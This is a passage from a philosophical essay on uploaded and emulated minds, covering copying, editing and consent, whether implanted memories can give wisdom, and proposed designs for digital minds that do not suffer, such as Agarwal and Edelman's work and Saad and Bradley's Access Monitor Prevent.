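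Eon Systems reports in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that its model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes. Hunger changes how a real fly responds to sugar, for example, but the model doesn't reproduce this. These are the most important omissions for the question of wisdom and suffering, because a mind without lasting internal states couldn't be in a mood, and one that couldn't learn would never become wiser. The model also doesn't copy any individual fly's memories.

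Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulations soon. They thought emulations might arrive only after artificial general intelligence, if at all, though AI could speed up the work.

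### Saving, copying and editing a mind

Suppose someone eventually uploads a person, and the upload is conscious, which some philosophers doubt. An engineer could then do things to the upload that biology doesn't allow. She could stop it, save its exact state and start it again later. She could also restore yesterday's version if today's went wrong, run two copies of the same version side by side, or change one connection and leave the rest alone.

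Saving and copying uploaded minds would probably be possible before editing them, because saving and copying don't require understanding the mind. Someone can photocopy a novel in a language she can't read without being able to rewrite the ending. The economist Robin Hanson relies on this difference in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of a world run by uploads, which he calls ems. He assumes that people can copy ems cheaply long before they can do more than tweak them.

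Even an exact edit can have unexpected effects. The connections that store a woman's memory of her husband probably help store other memories too, so an engineer who weakened them might also blur her memory of their children. The engineer could save the upload's state before each change, run the upload for an hour afterward to see what happened, and restore the saved version if he didn't like the result.

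This would protect the upload from permanent damage but not from suffering. If the engineer made 500 failed attempts and each caused an hour of anguish, there would have been 500 hours of anguish, even if the final version remembered none of it.

Anders Sandberg considered such experiments in "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014). He was mainly concerned with emulated animals, since scientists will probably make those first. He recommended assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original until there is evidence otherwise, so an emulated mouse would have the same protection as a real one. He also noted that scientists could give emulations perfect painkillers by blocking the relevant signals without side effects. But an engineer testing how an edit changes grief can't block the grief during the test.

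### Whether installed wisdom is wisdom

Suppose one uploaded woman lost her husband and grieved for years. Another has never married, but an engineer gave her a brain in exactly the same state, including memories of a husband who never existed. Raters who asked both women about Dawn and the headstone would get the same answers. Both women would also notice widows and offer them the same help.

If wisdom depends only on present abilities, the two women are equally wise, because they judge equally well. Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with people who remember an unreal past, gives some support to this view. If that turned out to be true, few people would conclude that their wisest friend was a fool.

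On other views, knowledge and virtue require a real history. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and, by coincidence, formed an exact replica of him from other matter. The replica would greet Davidson's friends by name, but Davidson denied that it could recognize them, because it had never met them. On this view, the second widow can't know anything about her marriage or have learned anything from it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defines a virtue as an excellence that a person acquires over time, so an excellent character that an engineer installed in an afternoon would not count as virtue.

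The two views agree on more than they seem to. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel with her brothers can go to the second widow, because she cares only how good the advice is. She should prefer the first widow if she wants to admire a person for what that person has been through. But the second widow has many false beliefs, and some of her advice depends on them. When she tells a newly bereaved man that her own grief became bearable after the second winter, he'll take it as evidence, although nobody's grief did so. If the engineer made up that detail, the advice could be wrong as well as badly supported. Wisdom includes humility about what one knows, so a woman this mistaken about her own evidence lacks part of wisdom, even if the mistake isn't her fault.

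The engineer could avoid most of this by telling her the truth. Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which surgeons copy some of Paul's memories of Venice into Jane's brain. Jane seems to remember a white church against a dark cloud, but she knows that Paul saw it. She can still learn from the memory what the church looked like. The second widow could likewise treat her memories as a record of someone else's marriage, if someone had really lived it.

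Telling her would also be a good test. If she still judged well after learning where her memories came from, her judgment did not depend on believing a false story. But she might be unable to cope, or stop caring about widows once she knew she wasn't one. In that case, the engineer would have given her only a belief that produced wise behavior for a while. The news would also be a shock, and possibly a grief of its own, since she would learn that she never had the husband she remembers.

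### One grief and 10,000 copies

Copying can give many minds a true memory of pain that only one person went through. Suppose an uploaded woman grieves for 100 hours and learns something valuable, and an engineer then copies her 10,000 times. Every copy remembers the grief, but only 100 hours of grief have taken place. If 10,000 people had each grieved for 100 hours, the total would have been 1,000,000 hours.

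How much suffering copying avoids depends on when the engineer makes the copies. If she made them after 50 hours, and the original and all the copies went through the other 50, the total would be 100 + 10,000 × 50 = 500,100 hours. Two running copies of the same mind have separate experiences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that two physically separate systems with the right organization are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person. Some philosophers would instead count identical experiences once. If they are right, the extra copies would add no suffering while they stayed exactly alike, but their experiences would differ as soon as anyone spoke to one of them.

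Remembering the grief may hurt each copy again. Suppose that each one spends six minutes a day in painful memories for a year. That adds up to 36.5 hours each, or 365,000 hours for the 10,000 copies, so the lesson now involves far more than the original 100 hours of suffering. Copying still avoids almost a million hours compared with having 10,000 people grieve separately, because they would have painful memories too, but it saves nothing compared with never giving anyone the grief. The engineer might soften the memory once, before copying, so that every copy inherits the milder version. She would have to check that the lesson survived, because every copy would also inherit any mistake.

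It isn't clear whether the copies are the woman who suffered. They can't all be identical to her, since they aren't identical to one another. Parfit thought this shouldn't worry them, because what matters is continuity of memory and character, which each copy has. Lewis argued in "Survival and Identity" (1976) that when one person divides into two, there were two people all along, who shared a single life until the division. On his view, every copy can truthfully claim to have suffered, because 10,000 people shared the same 100 hours. There is still a good case for counting that suffering once, because it was a single stretch of experience.

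The copies have a better claim to wisdom than the widow with the invented husband. Their memories come from a real death and real grief, so what they tell the newly bereaved man is true of someone, even if they disagree about who that person was. On Davidson's view, they also have a much better claim to knowledge than the replica of him in the swamp, which resembled him only by accident.

Consent is harder, because the original can agree to 100 hours of grief but the copies don't yet exist to be asked. Each copy will remember having agreed, which might satisfy some of them. Others might object that they agreed only because they expected to carry on with their old lives, and instead woke up as one of about 10,000 copies, without their house or husband. The original may also change her mind after 60 hours, when she knows what she agreed to. If people must be allowed to stop, some attempts will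 cause pain without teaching anything.

Saved states also make consent easier to fake. An employer could wake a saved copy, ask for its agreement and, if it refused, delete that version and try again with different words. After enough attempts, the copy might say yes and sincerely believe it had been asked only once. A record of its consent would be worthless without a record of the refusals.

In the grief example, 10,000 minds remember suffering that happened once, but Hanson shows how memory can also leave suffering out. Many of his ems are "spurs", copies made for a short task that end or retire when they finish it. An em could spend a day resting, make many spurs to do a day's work, and carry on as the version that rested. It would remember a life of leisure, although its copies had spent most of their time working. If the work was miserable, many copies would have suffered, and no surviving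 version would remember how much. Anyone who wanted to know how much an upload had suffered would need the computer's logs as well as the upload's testimony.

Copied wisdom would also be less varied than ordinary wisdom. Ten thousand copies of one grieving woman would share her blind spots. If she had concluded that people should keep busy after a death, a bereaved man who asked ten of the copies would hear the same advice ten times and might mistake it for a consensus. The copies could learn how other people grieve only from others who had grieved. A designer could instead make 100 copies each of 100 different mourners, which would still produce 10,000 minds, but the total grief would rise to 10,000 hours.

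### Minds that can change their feelings at will

In the cases so far, an engineer does the editing. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom instead imagines people who can alter their own mental states at will, an ability he calls autopotency. They live in a world where technology has solved every practical problem and machines do all the work. A widow there could choose how much grief to feel that evening. Bostrom asks what could still make such lives good.

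Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored, which these people could switch off, from having a boring life. A man who spent a century staring at a wall in delight would not be bored, but his life might still lack something. He describes several kinds of value that could survive. People would have pleasure, and they could take it in things that deserve it, such as music or a beautiful proof. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals, as players of a game do. They could also have reasons to act that depend on other people and on tradition. If the husband had wanted his wife to tend his grave herself, no machine could do it for her.

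A critic can reply with Bernard Williams's 1973 discussion of a fictional woman who has lived for 342 years and grown tired of everything. Williams thought that boredom could be a correct response to such a life. A person who isn't bored may have failed to notice how empty it has become. If so, someone who can switch off a feeling can also stop noticing what the feeling was about. Bostrom can answer that he treats feeling bored and having a boring life as separate questions. But somebody still has to ask whether the life is boring, and the man who is delighted by his wall has no obvious reason to.

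Grief has the same difficulty. At her worst moment, the widow would be tempted to turn it all the way down. She would then feel no distress to make her reconsider, and might see no reason to turn it back up. She could guard against this by deciding beforehand to grieve for a month and letting the computer enforce her decision. But then she couldn't end her grief just by wanting to, so she could suffer again, though by her own choice.

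Bostrom's people also have this freedom only because they don't have to earn a living. In Hanson's world, ems compete for work, most earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on, and employers choose which minds to copy. An em who insisted on grieving for a month would cost more than one who recovered in a few days. After many rounds of copying, few of the remaining ems might want to grieve, even if nobody had ever forced any of them to change.

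### Two designs for minds that do not suffer

A designer who builds a mind from scratch doesn't need to wait for it to choose. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, try to keep whatever consciousness contributes to learning and control while removing the suffering. They follow the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks a creature suffers when it identifies with a bad state it can't escape. People normally identify with a model of themselves that their brains construct, without noticing that it is a model. Agarwal and Edelman doubt that a designer can simply remove the self-model or the bad feelings. They cite simulations in which a mixture of good and bad feelings motivated agents better than good feelings alone. This result is also some evidence against Pearce's proposal.

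Agarwal and Edelman mainly propose changing what the mind identifies with. Metzinger describes a minimal kind of experience, reported by some advanced meditators, of wakefulness without any content. A designer could build a machine with a signal like the one that keeps the human brain awake, and train it to attend to that signal and identify with it. Bad feelings would still occur and guide the machine's behavior, but they would not happen to anyone. Agarwal and Edelman also expect such a machine to be kinder, because it would see no deep difference between itself and others.

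They also borrow an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. Designers often divide such a system into an "actor", which chooses what to do, and a "critic", which judges the results. A mind that identified only with its actor would experience the critic's penalties as something that happened to it. If its self-model included the critic, it would understand where the bad feeling came from and could see it ending as the work improved. A more drastic option is to turn the self-model off during routine work and have a monitoring program turn it back on for difficult choices or emergencies.

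The second idea is the least convincing. People already know that their consciences belong to them, and remorse still hurts. Agarwal and Edelman admit that the idea would not help a mind that pursued an impossible goal, and a widow who wants her husband back has such a goal. Turning the self-model off would spare a mind a lot of tedium, but the model would come back on for the decisions where people suffer most. The main idea depends heavily on Metzinger's theory and would be very hard to check. Agarwal and Edelman suggest giving the machines philosophical texts about consciousness during training. If a machine that had studied these texts reported that it had no self and didn't suffer, the report might be true, or the machine might only have learned to talk that way. Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether any of these changes would work without making the machine perform worse.

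The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley begin with that problem of checking. They propose a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent. It permits an advanced digital mind only if engineers could in principle reach it from a normal human brain by small steps that never change how the brain works. This requirement relies on an argument by David Chalmers:

1. Engineers replace a woman's neurons with chips that do the same job, a few at a time, while she looks at a red apple.
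2. Suppose that her experience at the end is very different, and the apple looks green to her.
3. Then her experience must have changed somewhere along the way, and engineers could switch back and forth between the versions just before and just after the change.
4. The apple would flicker between red and green, but she would notice nothing and keep calling it red, because the chips do exactly what the neurons did.
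5. It is hard to believe that a rational person could miss this, so the digital mind's experience is probably similar to hers.

If the argument works, people can tell what such a mind feels by comparing it with a human in the same state. Its owners could then watch its reports, behavior and emulated brain activity for the signs that accompany human suffering. They could keep it out of states that show them by protecting it from whatever would upset it or by changing how it reacts.

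A critic could object that the apple might turn green in steps too small to notice. Saad and Bradley also accept that the argument rules out only large differences in experience. The strategy is very restrictive too, because designers can't simply delete whatever part of the brain produces pain. No normal human brain works like the result, so the comparison would fail. Saad and Bradley therefore consider looser versions. Designers might copy what happens in pain asymbolia without its side effects, or compress or raise the whole range of feelings, much as Yudkowsky and Pearce suggest. They might also start from unusual humans. Jo Cameron would be an obvious candidate, since an upload of her might suffer very little without any editing. Each version would give designers more freedom but make it harder to know what the mind felt.

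The two designs conflict because Agarwal and Edelman would prevent suffering by making a mind unlike most people's, while Saad and Bradley would keep the mind like other people's so that we can tell whether it suffers. A machine that identified with bare wakefulness would fail Saad and Bradley's strict test, unless its designers could start from a human meditator who had already learned to identify that way.

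Neither design was meant to preserve the lessons of grief. The strict form of Access Monitor Prevent would stop an uploaded widow from grieving at all. Saad and Bradley accept that some suffering may be good overall because it brings knowledge or virtue, and they discuss allowing it when the mind has a life worth living and benefits from the suffering. But they worry that if people allowed a little digital suffering for good reasons, they would gradually come to allow a lot of it for bad reasons.

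### Who controls the edits

Sandberg pointed out that uploaded minds would be extremely vulnerable. Anyone with access to the computer could change, erase or copy an upload without its knowledge. A patient today can refuse a pill or walk out of a clinic, but an upload might not know that somebody had altered it. The safest default would be that nobody, including the company that owns the hardware, may edit an adult upload without its consent. A mind in unbearable distress may be unable to consent, so uploads would also need emergency rules like those that let doctors treat unconscious patients. Unlike a hospital, however, whoever runs an upload could pause it, which would stop the distress without editing the mind and allow time to decide what to do.

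Uploads would also need a way to undo changes. Restoring an old version would erase everything the upload had experienced since. A woman who had her grief removed in March and wanted it back in December would lose her memory of nine months of her children's lives. To undo only the edit, an engineer would have to work out what the grief would have become by December, which might again mean making somebody live through it. Undoing an edit would be much easier after a week than after ten years.

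An edited mind may never ask to have the change reversed, just as the young woman whose brain stimulator made her happy wanted to keep the setting. For a second opinion, an engineer could wake an unedited copy of the upload after a month and introduce it to the edited version. If the upload was a woman grieving for her husband, the copy might notice that the edited version no longer mentioned him. But the copy would still be grieving, so its judgement might be no better. It would also be a second person, who might object to being switched off again. A friend who had known her before the edit could make some of the same comparisons without anyone new being created.

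The worst danger is that owners will remove distress and leave its cause. Suppose a company runs an upload for 18 hours a day, and she becomes miserable. The company could shorten her hours or make her stop minding them. The second option would be cheaper, and a regulator who measured only suffering would approve. Access Monitor Prevent has this weakness, because it tells owners to keep minds out of certain states but lets them do so by changing how the minds react. The President's Council had a similar worry about a criminal who would be glad if his victim took propranolol, except that here whoever causes the harm could also change the victim's reaction to it.

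A better rule would require owners to look for the cause before they edited the distress, and to fix that cause if they could. They would also have to record the upload's complaints and let an outsider read the record. The upload should keep the judgement that 18 hours is too long, even if it no longer hurts, and have the power to refuse. These protections could still fail, because someone who could edit her feelings could edit her judgement too. To check for this, an inspector could compare her answers with those of a copy saved before she started the job.

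The rule is less useful to the widow because nobody can fix the cause of her grief, so removing some of the grief wouldn't hide a wrong that somebody ought to put right. But her employer might still offer to remove all of it for free so that she could return to work on Monday.
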